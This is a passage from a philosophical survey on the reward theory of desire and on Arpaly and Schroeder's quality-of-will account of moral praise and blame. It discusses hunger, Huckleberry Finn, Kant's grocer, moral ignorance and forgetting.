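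His example is a young lawyer who has long wanted to become a partner in a leading firm. As she finds out what the life is like, repeated disappointment weakens the desire. The traditional explanation is that she has learned only facts, because she always wanted a satisfying life and had a false belief about how to get one. This is the reply about mistaken content that Pober offered on behalf of Arpaly and Schroeder, applied to a career instead of a candy bar.

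Railton's answer draws on David Hume, whom philosophers usually credit with the traditional view. Hume observed that people prefer a small benefit now to a much larger one later, even when they are convinced that the later one is better. Since their beliefs are correct, Railton locates the mistake in their desires. If desires can be out of proportion to the value of their objects, then experience can correct them, and this is learning as much as a change of belief is.

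This account describes the lawyer well, but it needs a standard for her desire to match. One candidate is the reward she receives. By that standard, her desire is too strong if being a partner is less rewarding than she expects, and Railton's account becomes very close to Pober's. But Railton also writes of "actual value", which suggests that something could be rewarding and still not worth wanting. A cruel man may find humiliating people as rewarding as he had hoped, so his desire is accurate by the standard of received reward. Something is surely wrong with it, but he couldn't discover what from learning signals.

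### Hunger

Hunger is a useful case for separating reward received from reward expected, because it can change how rewarding food is before an animal has had a chance to learn about the change. Schroeder holds that a hungry person's desire for food derives from a desire for a steady internal state. Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, argues instead that hunger is a basic drive and not a desire of any kind, because experiments on incentive learning show that drives and desires influence action in different ways.

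In experiments of this kind, rats learn to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while they are full. When they are later hungry, they don't press the lever more until they have eaten the food while hungry and found out how good it is in that state. Similarly, rats that have eaten the food only when hungry keep pressing for it when they are full.

The first rats are in Marge's position and the second are in Homer's. If pressing the lever shows what a rat wants, its desires follow what it has learned to expect, as Pober would predict. But hungry rats visit the food tray more often without having to learn anything first. So the rats' behaviour doesn't all follow one stored expectation, and whether a hungry rat counts as wanting the food depends on which behaviour we measure.

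Matthen takes the opposite view in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, holding that hunger is itself a desire to eat and doesn't derive from any other desire. He argues that being hungry is enough to give someone a reason to eat, and that this reason behaves as reasons from desire normally do. A man due at a doctoral examination can notice his hunger and decide to wait. If he is absorbed in a difficult paper, he may not notice his hunger, and then it doesn't lead him to eat.

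Matthen also thinks that satisfying hunger is rewarding. If a hungry visitor to a strange city wanders down a side street and finds something delicious, she is more likely to go that way the next time she is hungry there. If Schroeder were right, the reward would be the return of her blood sugar to normal. That happens some time after she eats, but the food seems to be rewarding straight away. Railton mentions a related finding that dogs whose stomachs were kept full through a feeding tube still strongly wanted to eat when they saw food.

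These points are less decisive than they look, because learning signals move from a reward to its earliest reliable sign. If the visitor's brain has learned from a lifetime of meals that a good taste comes before a rise in blood sugar, the taste will produce a signal immediately even if blood sugar is the real reward. The same could be true of the dogs. Ruling this out would require showing that a taste stays rewarding to an animal for which it has never led to nourishment.

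Matthen says that his disagreement with Schroeder and Butlin comes down to what makes a desire derived. He counts a desire as derived only if the person reached it by reasoning, and nobody becomes hungry by reasoning. Schroeder and Butlin also count as derived a general disposition that shows itself in particular conditions, however this comes about. Matthen's diagnosis explains the dispute with Schroeder quite well, but it doesn't answer Butlin, who argues that hunger changes how rewarding food is, and that a state which does this has a different role from a desire for any particular food.

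### How a sign comes to be wanted for itself

Adults want many things for their own sake that they didn't want as babies. Pober notes that people can come to desire a sign of reward intrinsically, and he cites Railton on how this happens.

A boy helps his grandfather sort old coins and always gets a sweet afterwards. At first the coins matter to him only as a sign of the sweet. In the longer formula, seeing the coins raises his expected reward, V, but handling them adds nothing to r. If the coins never came to matter in any other way, he would lose interest soon after the sweets stopped. Each afternoon without a sweet would produce a negative signal, until the coins no longer led him to expect a reward.

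For the boy to want the coins for themselves, handling them has to become rewarding. Railton's account suggests that this could happen because the boy already sees the coins favourably, so he spends time on them and looks at them closely. He starts to expect satisfaction from the coins as well as from the sweets that follow. If he does find the dates and the worn faces satisfying, he will favour the coins more, and he may go on collecting long after his grandfather has run out of sweets. Whether he does is a fair test of whether the desire has become intrinsic.

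Arpaly and Schroeder could describe this in two ways. Perhaps the coins would have been rewarding from the start if he had looked at them properly. In that case he is like Marge, and on their theory he has discovered an old desire. Or perhaps the afternoons with his grandfather changed his brain so that coins became rewarding, in which case the desire is new. The prediction-error formula can't explain this second kind of change, because it specifies how V changes and takes r as given. A full account of how people acquire new intrinsic desires would also have to explain how r changes.

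On Pober's theory, the boy can gain a new desire without any change in r, because a new expectation is enough. The theory also allows for desires that no experience has ever supported. Railton gives the example of advertisements that show expensive watches on attractive, confident people. A man who sees enough of them may save up for such a watch, think about it constantly, and then feel little when he wears it. On the reward theory, he never wanted the watch itself, though he may have wanted the admiration he thought it would bring. On Pober's theory, if the advertisements affected his reward system and not only his beliefs, he did want the watch, and he will stop wanting it as his expectations adjust to what owning it is like.

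## Good will, ill will and moral indifference

Arpaly and Schroeder judge actions by the desires behind them, so they need to say when a person acts on a desire. The desire must do more than cause the action. Donald Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. These thoughts unnerve him so badly that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the fall, and the fall got him what he wanted, but he didn't drop the man for a reason.

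Hurka (2014), in *Many Faces of Virtue*, explains Arpaly and Schroeder's account of acting for a reason. On this account, people act for a reason when their desires and beliefs cause an action because they make it reasonable. "Reasonable" means only that the action makes sense given what the person wants and believes. A ruthless climber who drops his partner to save his own strength acts for a reason, though a terrible one. If he had believed that letting go wouldn't help him, he would have held on. A nervous climber who loosens his grip out of horror at his own wish to drop his partner might have done so even if he had believed that letting go wouldn't help him.

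### Acting for a reason without deliberating

This definition leaves out deliberation, which many philosophers consider essential. McAninch (2015) discusses a "guidance condition", which Christine Korsgaard accepts, that people act for a reason only if they reflect and recognise it as a reason. Otherwise, the argument goes, their actions aren't really their own, and nobody can properly hold them responsible.

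Arpaly and Schroeder reply that people would then have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. This regress argument assumes that deliberating is itself an action that people do for reasons. Atheist Ethicist's *Deliberation* (2018), a blog post on the book, gives some support for this assumption with everyday examples. People can choose whether to deliberate, an employer can order them to do it, and alcohol impairs it, as it impairs driving.

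Opponents might avoid the regress by saying that a person acts for a reason as long as she could have deliberated about the action. Arpaly and Schroeder think this also leads to a regress, because her reason for deliberating would then depend on further possible deliberation. But nobody has to carry out a merely possible deliberation, so an endless series of them seems less absurd. Holton's doubt about the regress argument seems fair here.

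Another defence is that deliberation is the only action people can do for a reason without deliberating first. This is less convincing, because if a man can start thinking about a problem for a reason without weighing up whether to, it is hard to see why he can't switch on a light in a dark room in the same way.

In *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, Schlosser looks for a middle way between the view that reasons work through desire and belief and the view that they work through deliberation. He proposes that people act for reasons when they take something as a reason. Arpaly and Schroeder don't require even this. Badhwar (2016) notes in *Comments on In Praise of Desire* that they hold that intrinsic desires, rather than the recognition of reasons, ultimately explain or justify what people do. This matters for praise because someone might respond to a good reason without recognising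 it as one, as Arpaly thinks Huckleberry Finn does.

### The account of praise and blame

Arpaly and Schroeder call their view Spare Conativism ("conative" describes mental states such as desire). They hold that people deserve praise for right actions that show good will, and blame for wrong actions that show ill will or indifference. Good will is complete if it is a desire for the whole of the right or good, "correctly conceptualized" (as Koi quotes them), and partial if it is a desire for only some part of it. Ill will can be partial in the same way.

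A person can have partial good will, caring about some of morality but not the rest. Suppose that morality consists of keeping promises, helping people and not harming them. A man might care about promise-keeping for its own sake and about nothing else on the list. He would still deserve praise for keeping a promise at great personal sacrifice, even if he was callous in other ways.

In *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly tells three versions of a story in which Jeanne is rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings. In one, she comes from a place where people say "shut up" all the time, and she has never met anyone who minded, so she hurts him only by accident. In another, she wants to let off steam after a long day and doesn't care enough that Joseph will be hurt. She deserves blame for indifference. In the last, she enjoys making people suffer and wants to hurt him. This is ill will, and she deserves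 more blame for it.

Ill will makes a given wrong worse, but a person with ill will isn't always worse than an indifferent one. Arpaly compares someone who likes to unnerve his subordinates with someone who kills for profit. The killer may not want to hurt anybody, but he deserves far more blame because he cares so little about other people that he will kill them for money.

### The shopkeeper and the asymmetry

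Kant described a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing, but few people would give him moral credit for it. Arpaly asks us to imagine a world in which an invisible hand ensures that the profit motive always leads people to act rightly. The grocer still seems to deserve no credit in that world, so the risk that the profit motive will eventually lead him to cheat doesn't seem to explain why he deserves none.

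She says this is because his reasons have nothing to do with what makes fair pricing right. She compares him with a man who reads *Lolita* because he loves scandal. He has picked a very good novel, but what attracts him to it isn't what makes it good. In *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, Cunningham (2021) gives a more modern example, a shopper who avoids sweatshop goods merely to fit in with her ethically conscious friends.

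The grocer example also shows that a lack of good will is enough for blame, but a lack of ill will isn't enough for praise. If the grocer had cheated a child because he cared only about profit, he would deserve blame even though he wished her no harm. But when he charges her fairly, wishing her no harm doesn't earn him praise.

The book's wording makes the contrast a little less sharp. In a passage quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *Praise and Condemnation 02* (2018), Arpaly and Schroeder say that people can also deserve praise for acting out of "indifference to the lure of the wrong or bad". This makes more sense when others feel the lure, since otherwise nearly everyone would constantly deserve praise for not being cruel. Suppose most guards at a prison enjoy humiliating the prisoners, but one doesn't join in because it doesn't appeal to him. He seems to deserve some credit, though less than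 if he cared about the prisoners. The grocer still deserves none, because he charges fair prices out of a desire for profit, not indifference to cheating.

### How much praise or blame

The strength of a person's intrinsic desire for the right or good determines how much good will they have. When Arpaly wrote *Moral Worth*, she took moral concern to be a form of desire but had no theory of desire to explain its strength, so she relied on three signs. People who care more about morality are harder to stop from acting on it. They also tend to feel more guilt, anger and admiration about moral matters, and they notice such matters more, as a bird-lover notices the bird on the roof. She made clear that caring does not consist in any of these signs. A thirsty woman, for example, may feel her desire for a drink more intensely than her concern for her friends without caring more about the drink.

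The reward theory fills this gap. If it is correct, her concern for her friends is a large reward in the technical sense and the drink is a small one, whatever she feels this afternoon. Arpaly also treats how long a concern has lasted only as evidence of its depth. A teacher who hasn't missed a class in twenty-six years is probably devoted to his students, but one who came to care about hers a few months ago may be just as devoted. This is Arpaly's answer to anyone who, like Burdman, counts persistence as one kind of strength, at least where praise is concerned.

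Arpaly illustrates differences in praise with three people who give to charity. The first keeps giving even when severe depression makes it hard for her to think about others. The second gives as long as nothing is troubling her. The third gives because a charity happens to phone on a Sunday morning while her credit card is within reach of the bed. All of them act for moral reasons, but the depressed woman deserves the most praise and the woman in bed very little.

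Blame works the other way round. The more concern it would have taken to do the right thing, the less blame a person deserves for not doing it. A rough model makes this clearer. Suppose that people do the right thing whenever their moral concern is stronger than whatever is pulling against it:

- If a person does right against a pull of strength c, her concern is greater than c.
- If she fails to do right against a pull of strength c, her concern is no greater than c.

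In one of Arpaly's examples, Mary doesn't return a friend's book because it is freezing outside. If the pull of staying in has strength 1, her concern is at most 1, which isn't much. If a man in an occupied country refuses to hide a Jewish family from the Nazis, and the pull of fear has strength 100, his refusal shows only that his concern is at most 100, which is true of nearly everyone. Arpaly suggests that hiding the family may be morally required even though people who fail to do it aren't particularly blameworthy.

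The model is only rough, because tiredness or depression can weaken a desire's effect on action without weakening the desire. It also raises the question of whether credit depends on how much concern lies behind an action or on how much the action shows. The second is more plausible, and it fits Koi's summary of the book, on which people deserve praise or blame for an action insofar as it manifests good will, ill will or indifference. On the first, a saint would deserve enormous credit for returning a book, even though doing so shows only a little good will.

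### Reflecting on someone and holding them to account

The chapter on credit and blame begins by distinguishing attributability from accountability, terms that come from the philosopher Gary Watson. An action is attributable to a person if it expresses what she is like, so that it reflects well or badly on her. She is accountable for it if others can fairly make demands of her, resent her for failing to meet them, and perhaps punish her. Suppose a boy grows up among cruel people and becomes cruel himself. When he torments a classmate, the action expresses real cruelty and reflects badly on him. Someone could accept this and still doubt whether it would be fair to punish him as harshly as a boy with a kinder upbringing.

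Arpaly's definition of an action's moral worth includes both how far the action "speaks well of the agent" and how much praise or blame the agent deserves. It doesn't cover whether anyone should express that praise or blame. A widower who snaps at his guests after the funeral may deserve some blame, but it would be unkind to tell him so.

The quality of will account is more convincing about what an action shows about someone than about what others may do in response. A desire can be cruel whatever its origin, even if the person could not have got rid of it. But resentment and punishment burden people, which raises the question of whether they had a fair chance to avoid them. This distinction is also another reason to expect praise and blame to differ. *Worthy of Praise* examines gratitude and esteem, and concludes that praiseworthiness is not the mirror image of the blameworthiness that goes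 with resentment, indignation and guilt. People who deserve gratitude have often done more than anyone could demand of them.

### Wanting the right thing in the right way

Good will has to be a desire for the right or good "correctly conceptualized" because a person can want something under one description and not under another. Lois Lane wants to marry Superman but not Clark Kent, although they are the same man. Suppose that acting rightly consists of treating people with respect, and that a clerk's office rulebook happens to require exactly that. If the clerk wants to follow the rulebook for its own sake, he wants something that is in fact right. But he doesn't have good will, because he thinks of it as following the rules. In a crueller office, he would have followed crueller rules just as gladly.

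In another passage that Atheist Ethicist quotes, Arpaly and Schroeder describe the correct concepts as "the concepts deployed in grasping the correct normative moral theory", so which concepts are correct depends on which moral theory is correct. For example, if an action is right because it produces the most happiness, good will is a desire that people be happy, thought of in those terms. If it is right because it respects people, good will is a desire to respect people.

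The requirement explains one of Arpaly's more disturbing cases. Ron is an extremist who believes that killing people isn't generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would very much like to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He is right that he shouldn't kill her, but what makes killing her wrong has nothing to do with her being Jewish, so Arpaly thinks he deserves no praise for leaving her alone.

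A wish to be a moral person can also fall short of good will. Arpaly's example is Emma Bovary. After a love affair ends badly, Emma sews clothes for the poor and feeds tramps in her kitchen, but she loses interest in orphans as soon as she has a new lover. She seems to love the romance of being good, and her concern for the poor doesn't go very deep.

Arpaly and Schroeder don't say which moral theory is correct, so their account alone can't determine who deserves praise. A woman who cares about respect but not happiness has good will under one theory and may have none under another. Arpaly accepts this and says a full account of moral worth has to wait until we know what makes actions right. This limitation seems reasonable, because judging which actions are right also requires a moral theory.

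A more serious difficulty would arise if the correct moral theory were very technical. Hardly anyone would then think in its terms, so hardly anyone would have complete good will. Partial good will reduces this difficulty somewhat, since even a complicated theory would probably include familiar ideas such as suffering or respect. But if the correct theory included none of the ideas ordinary people live by, the account would imply that ordinary kindness deserves no praise, and most people would take that as a reason to reject the account or the theory.

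### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping a slave to escape is stealing from the owner. His conscience torments him, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when he meets two slave hunters, he can't do it. He tells them that the man on the raft is white, then keeps them away with an elaborate lie about smallpox. Afterwards he thinks he has been weak.

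Jonathan Bennett brought the case into philosophy in 1974 in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*. He saw it as a conflict between a bad morality and natural sympathy, by which he meant any fellow-feeling, as opposed to a judgement about what one ought to do. Sympathy can also conflict with a good morality. In Bennett's example, a sick child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. She might do wrong if she gave in to her sympathy.

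Arpaly thinks Huck can't betray Jim largely because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself. During the weeks on the raft, Huck has noticed many things without stopping to think about them: Jim talks as he does, knows the same things and shares his superstitions. Huck even finds himself apologising to Jim, which was unthinkable for a white boy in that society. So the reason that moves him to protect Jim is the reason that makes it right, although he believes it is wrong. If he were merely squeamish about seeing a man in chains, Arpaly would agree that he deserves no praise.

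Arpaly and Schroeder call this inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's judgement about what is best. It is inverse when the judgement is mistaken and the action is right. In the terms of their later book, Huck intrinsically desires that everybody be treated with respect, and protecting Jim is an instance of treating someone with respect. He also wants to uphold a slave owner's property rights, but this desire doesn't produce his action, so it doesn't affect how much credit he deserves for it.

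Whether Huck deserves praise for protecting Jim depends on what he wants. Suppose he wants never to turn in a friend, whatever the friend has done. He would still protect Jim, but he would also protect a friend who was about to commit a massacre. Wanting to protect one's friends no matter what isn't wanting what is right, so this Huck deserves no praise. He doesn't deserve blame either, even though he is indifferent to everything except friendship, because Arpaly and Schroeder blame people for wrong actions, and protecting Jim is right. His indifference is still a fault, and he would deserve blame for it if he ever hid a murderer.

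Inverse akrasia doesn't always earn much praise either. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, complained in his diaries of attacks of "weakness", in which he felt compassion for the regime's victims. Arpaly imagines that one evening Goebbels is too tired to suppress the feeling and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acts for the same reason as Huck, his compassion is so shallow that it affects what he does only when he is exhausted. Huck's concern for Jim overcomes what he has believed all his life even when he isn't tired.

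In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton has since questioned whether anyone is quite like Arpaly's Huck. Holton compares the case with blindsight, a condition in which people seem to respond to things they aren't aware of seeing. Arpaly's Huck would have moral blindsight, since he responds to a moral reason without any idea that it is one. Holton thinks Twain's Huck is merely confused. When Twain read the chapter aloud on a tour in 1895, he added a line in which Huck says, "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". In a version from the following year, Huck complains that his conscience would have kept him awake for a week if he had given Jim up, and that it is about to do the same because he didn't. Holton infers that Huck already half recognises that betraying Jim would be wrong, since otherwise he would have had nothing to feel guilty about.

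He finds the same problem with the example of Oskar Schindler. Arpaly and Schroeder relied on Steven Spielberg's film and described Schindler as a cynical businessman who mistook his own decency for weakness. In the well-researched book the film is based on, Schindler is disgusted by the persecution of the Jews almost from the start and knows very well why he is saving people.

Holton allows that moral blindsight is possible, but he gives two reasons to expect it to be rare. First, people like to think well of themselves, so someone who acts for a good reason will usually be glad to notice it. Second, sympathy tends to change what people believe. Just as seeing a cup on the table makes a person believe there is a cup there, feeling for someone in trouble tends to make her believe she ought to help, even if she has been taught otherwise.

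Arpaly replied to such doubts in 2015 that her argument didn't depend on whether she had understood Twain correctly. Julia Markovits had written in 2010 that we need only be able to imagine someone who does right while really believing it to be wrong. Holton answers that readers admire Huck because of many pages about him and Jim, and that we can't assume they would admire him in the same way if his beliefs were different.

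This is a fair warning about how to use the novel, but Arpaly has more ordinary examples. She describes a student who waves his copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his friends. People tend to think well of such a student. He may sometimes suspect that his theory is wrong, as Holton would expect, but it would be odd to give him credit for his kindness only at those moments.

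Arpaly grants that moral beliefs matter and that Huck would be a better person if his convictions weren't appalling. A boy who can't tell his virtues from his vices may work hard to make himself worse, and some right actions, such as voting well, are very difficult for people who can't think clearly about morality.

### Whether people must want to do right as such

On the rival accounts of moral worth, credit requires a concern with rightness itself. Suppose two sisters visit a lonely neighbour. One goes because he is lonely and a visit will cheer him up. The other goes because it is the right thing to do, and she would stop if someone convinced her that it wasn't. Arpaly, Schroeder and Markovits give credit for responding to what makes the visit right, such as the neighbour's loneliness, rather than to the fact that it is right.

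Zoë Johnson King argued for the second motive in 2020. As Holton reports her argument, people do something by accident if they have no idea that they are doing it, and nobody deserves moral credit for doing the right thing by accident. On this argument, Arpaly's Huck deserves no moral credit, because he has no idea that he is doing the right thing.

Holton thinks the first premise is false, and his counterexample is riding a bicycle. To turn left, a cyclist first has to turn the handlebars briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Children learn to do this without realising it, and most adults would deny that they do it. Yet they do it reliably whenever they need to, so it is not an accident. Experienced cyclists even do it when they first get on a tricycle, which then goes the wrong way. Holton doesn't think Huck is much like the cyclist, since Huck notices what he is doing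 and agonises over it, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general principle about what counts as an accident.

Arpaly also thinks that creditable actions can't be accidents, but she means something different by "accident". For her, the grocer does right by accident because his reason for charging fair prices has nothing to do with why it is right. Huck's reason does, so in this sense he doesn't do right by accident. Nathan Howard makes a broader reply in *One Desire Too Many*, arguing that the worry about accidents gives us no reason to make a desire for rightness as such part of virtue.

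Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, thinks that neither side can consistently hold all the views it wants to. People usually assume that a praiseworthy action is never an accident, and that its worth doesn't depend on what the person would have done in other circumstances. For example, a nurse who stays late with a frightened patient deserves credit even if she would have gone home had her son been in a school play. But saying that an action was no accident seems to imply that it would still have happened if circumstances had been a little different. Isserow concludes that we need to reconsider which kind of accident matters, and this applies to Arpaly as much as to Johnson King.

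A concern for rightness can't be enough on its own, because Ron the extremist has one. Sliwa (2016) argues in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* that a right action has moral worth if and only if the person is motivated by both a concern for doing what is right and knowledge that the action is right. Ron's belief that he shouldn't kill Tamara is true, but it rests on a racist falsehood, so it isn't knowledge. Huck, as Arpaly describes him, believes that he is doing wrong, so he doesn't know that he is doing right.

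| Who acts | Praise for responding to what makes the action right? | Praise for wanting to do right as such? | Praise on Sliwa's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's grocer | No | No | No |
| Ron, who spares Tamara | No | Yes | No |
| Huck, as Arpaly reads him | Yes | No | No |

Sliwa's condition and Arpaly's account both give the right result for Ron, but Arpaly's does so without needing to mention knowledge. The two differ over Huck. Sliwa could say that readers admire Huck's good heart, which isn't the same as giving him credit for what he did. But his good heart made him lie to the slave hunters, so it is difficult to admire his heart and give him no credit for the lie.

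Recent work has concentrated on whether moral worth requires moral knowledge. Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, describes two people who each text a rabbi with a moral question. One gets an answer from the rabbi, who is wise, and the other gets the same answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone. Both have good reason to trust the answer, and both act on it. The first knows what is right and the second has only a justified belief that happens to be true, yet Sinhababu thinks they deserve equal credit. Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, replies that such cases don't show convincingly that knowledge is unnecessary.

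Sinhababu seems right that a theft neither person knows about shouldn't affect how much credit they deserve. But this doesn't show that Huck deserves credit. Both people with the rabbi's number believe they are doing right, so someone could accept that credit doesn't require knowledge and still hold that it requires a justified belief, which Huck lacks.

Cunningham's version of the requirement is easier for Huck to meet. Cunningham thinks Arpaly's account wrongly credits people who respond to the right facts without understanding why those facts matter. On his view, people deserve credit only if they know how to respond to the reasons that make an action right and know the particular facts that are those reasons. Huck knows that Jim is a person and a friend who trusts him. If weeks on the raft have taught Huck how to treat such a person, he may have the know-how Cunningham requires, much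 as a child can know how to steer a bicycle while being wrong about how she does it.

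## Moral ignorance, forgetting, psychopathy and implanted desires

Huck does right while believing that it is wrong. People much more often do wrong while believing that it is right, and some philosophers think this usually excuses them. Gideon Rosen's best-known example is an ancient Hittite lord who buys and sells people, makes them work without pay and splits up their families when it suits him. His slaves are war captives, so he needn't think they are inferior, and he knows that being a slave is awful. But nobody has ever suggested to him that keeping slaves is wrong, and if he had thought it was wrong, he would have acted differently.

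### Believing that a wrong is right

Rosen accepts that the lord acts wrongly. In Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, the crucial distinction is between an act's being wrong and a person's being responsible for it. Rosen and Michael Zimmerman both argue that the lord deserves no blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) reconstructs their argument, which goes roughly like this:

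1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance deserves blame for it only if she deserves blame for being ignorant.
2. She deserves blame for being ignorant only if her ignorance results from something she did or failed to do, such as not asking a question, in full awareness that this was wrong.
3. Full awareness means consciously believing at the time that the action is wrong, all things considered.
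4. All this is as true of ignorance about morality as of ignorance about facts.
5. So people deserve blame only for knowingly doing wrong, or for the results of having knowingly done wrong.

The second premise rests on the idea that people can't simply decide what to believe. If they deserve blame for a belief, it must be because of how they handled the evidence. If they handled it badly without realising, we have to look for an earlier moment when they did realise. The lord had no such moment, because he has never heard an argument against slavery. Since people rarely do wrong while consciously thinking they shouldn't, the argument implies that most everyday blame is mistaken.

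On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, the lord does deserve blame. When he sells a child away from her mother, he knows what this will do to them and does it for his own convenience. That shows how little he cares about them, whatever he thinks about slavery.

Rosen's argument starts from cases like Anne's, who puts cyanide in Bill's coffee because she thinks it is sugar. She deserves no blame. According to Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, this is because nothing Anne knows about her action could make it blameworthy. But the lord knows that he is enslaving people, which is what makes his action wrong. So Anne's case shows that people have an excuse if they don't know the facts that make an action wrong, but not that they have one if they know those facts and fail to draw the moral conclusion.

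This seems right, so the fourth premise depends mainly on whether readers already find the lord blameless. Harman also rejects the first premise. Alice thinks the white powder is as likely to be cyanide as sugar, and she puts it in Bob's coffee anyway. She doesn't know that she is poisoning him, but she deserves blame whether or not her ignorance is her fault.

Some critics of Rosen say that slaveholders must have half known that slavery was wrong, or must have avoided thinking about it. *Does moral ignorance excuse* (2024) argues that if they weren't fully ignorant, we need to explain how they could act so badly, and that the plausible explanations imply either that they don't deserve blame or that we are in no position to blame them. Harman doesn't face this problem because she allows that people can think carefully about morality and still get it badly wrong. She thinks they can deserve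 blame even so, and that they are unlucky to have grown up in circumstances that made them morally bad in some respects.

In *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"*, Arpaly also accepts that moral mistakes can be honest, meaning that they don't result from self-deception, hatred or any other bad motive. Her example is the belief that masturbation is wrong, which Kant held and which led to cruelty to children. Most people believed it because everyone had told them so, which is also how people acquire many of their factual beliefs.

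Arpaly thinks an honest mistake about facts can excuse. For example, a mother has an excuse if she reluctantly discourages her daughter from studying abstract subjects because she honestly believes a reputable doctor who says it will damage the girl's reproductive organs. But many people who cite false claims don't have this excuse. A violent homophobe may say that homosexuality is a disease, but he doesn't attack people with other diseases, and he would find another pretext if he gave up the belief. She also recalls a man who didn't believe that catcalls upset women because no study had shown it. Another man asked him whether we need a study to show that men don't like being punched in the face. If the first man had cared more about women, he would already have noticed the evidence.

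Arpaly uses cases like Huck's to argue that even honest moral ignorance is no excuse. Someone who gives a patient vitamins, believing they are poison, deserves no credit for helping, so honest ignorance of fact removes credit as well as blame. If moral ignorance worked the same way, it would remove Huck's credit for protecting Jim. But Huck deserves credit, so moral ignorance must work differently. Arpaly cites a study by Faraci and Shoemaker in which people judged characters like Huck to be quite praiseworthy, though imperfect.

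Hartford (2019), in *Moral and Factual Ignorance*, responds with a version of the Huck Finn case in which the mistake is factual. Smith is an American father in the 1950s who has read convincing data from doctors that women are happier as housewives. He thinks he ought to keep his daughters out of college. But it troubles him to refuse them what he gave his sons, so he pays for them to go, worrying that he is making them miserable. He still seems to deserve credit, even though he is mistaken about the facts. The woman with the vitamins gets no credit because she meant to do harm, not because she was mistaken.

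Hartford concludes that, on a quality of will account, either kind of ignorance excuses if and only if it shows that the action didn't come from ill will or indifference. If she is right, Arpaly and Schroeder can't rule out in advance that moral ignorance sometimes excuses. She points out that the victims of a false moral belief often share it. Smith's daughters might have agreed that they had no business going to college, and it is hard to see ill will or callousness in that.

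Hartford's view seems to fit the account better than Arpaly's own. Suppose a Victorian father beats his son for masturbating because he believes it is his duty, though he loves the boy and hates doing it. On the rough model of blame used for the man who refuses to hide a family from the Nazis, someone who gives in to a strong pull deserves less blame than someone who gives in to a weak one. The father's sense of duty pulls hard against his concern for his son, while the Hittite lord gives in to mere convenience. So the father deserves less blame than the lord, although both are equally ignorant. A Nazi's sense of duty may be as strong as the father's, but if it draws on hatred of his victims, it involves ill will, which makes him more blameworthy.

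Rosen objects that it is unfair to blame someone who blamelessly sees no compelling moral reason to act differently. Other critics add that people deserve harsh treatment only if we could reasonably have expected them to do better. Matthew Talbert replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that it isn't unfair to blame someone who has harmed us knowingly and deliberately. A slave needn't stop resenting the lord who sold her child when she learns that he never doubted his right to do it. The reply is convincing about resentment, but less so about punishment, because punishing the lord would make him suffer for failing to see what nobody around him saw.

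If moral ignorance doesn't excuse, we need another explanation of why people are so lenient toward grandparents who hit their children when everyone did. Arpaly gives the example of Vera, a vegan who isn't angry with her friends for eating meat, even though she thinks most of them know they shouldn't and are unwilling to give it up. One possible explanation is that we judge how blameworthy people are by comparing them with an ordinary person of their time and place. This would imply that a slaveholder becomes less blameworthy as more of his neighbours buy slaves. Arpaly's other suggestion avoids that result. Anger involves displeasure, which depends on what a person is used to, and Vera is used to people eating meat. Her friends' behaviour is no worse than her reward system predicts, so it barely bothers her, however blameworthy they are.

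### Forgetting and failing to act

In *Quality of Will and (Some) Unusual Behavior*, Arpaly illustrates a "self-interest heuristic", which is to ask whether a person behaves the same way when her own interests are at stake. In the example, Ophelia, a historian, emails her colleague Amina to ask about an article. Amina waits a day or two to see if she can remember the title, and then forgets to reply. Ophelia says Amina would have remembered if someone famous had asked. The department's administrator disagrees, because Amina also forgets emails about her own tenure case and loses cheques made out to her. The test isn't perfect, since some people don't care much about their own interests.

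The same test applies to a man who forgets a close friend's birthday. If he never forgets a football match or his own appointments, he probably doesn't care about his friend as much as he should. If he forgets everything, the lapse is weak evidence of how much he cares. Forgetting is evidence of indifference but doesn't prove it, since people who are tired or distracted can forget things they care about.

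George Sher describes a harder case. On a hot day, Alessandra leaves the family dog in her van while she fetches her children from school, which normally takes a few minutes. This time, a complicated dispute about a punishment keeps her there for hours. She forgets the dog and comes back to find it unconscious. Nothing suggests that she doesn't care about the dog, so on Arpaly and Schroeder's account she deserves no blame for forgetting it. Many people would say she deserves some, and they would probably be more certain if she had forgotten a baby.

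Philosophers known as capacitarians agree with them. Capacitarians think Alessandra can deserve blame because she could and should have remembered the dog. Her memory works normally, and the dispute was distracting but not overwhelming. Talbert and Neil Levy reply that people see the terrible outcome and wrongly infer that she didn't care. But a 2019 study by Murray and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that people's judgements in such cases depend mainly on whether the person had a good opportunity to remember, not on how much she cared. If so, ordinary blame doesn't always follow quality of will, and Arpaly and Schroeder have to say that some of it is mistaken.

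Capacitarians have a problem too, because having a good memory doesn't give a person control over whether a particular thought comes to her at the right moment. Harman accepts that no step guarantees that someone will remember, but thinks that a parent who forgets to collect her child from school deserves blame even if she took reasonable precautions. Harman offers Arpaly's explanation of blame as one way to develop her own view, but that explanation is hard to combine with this judgment, because the parent may care about her child as much as anyone does.

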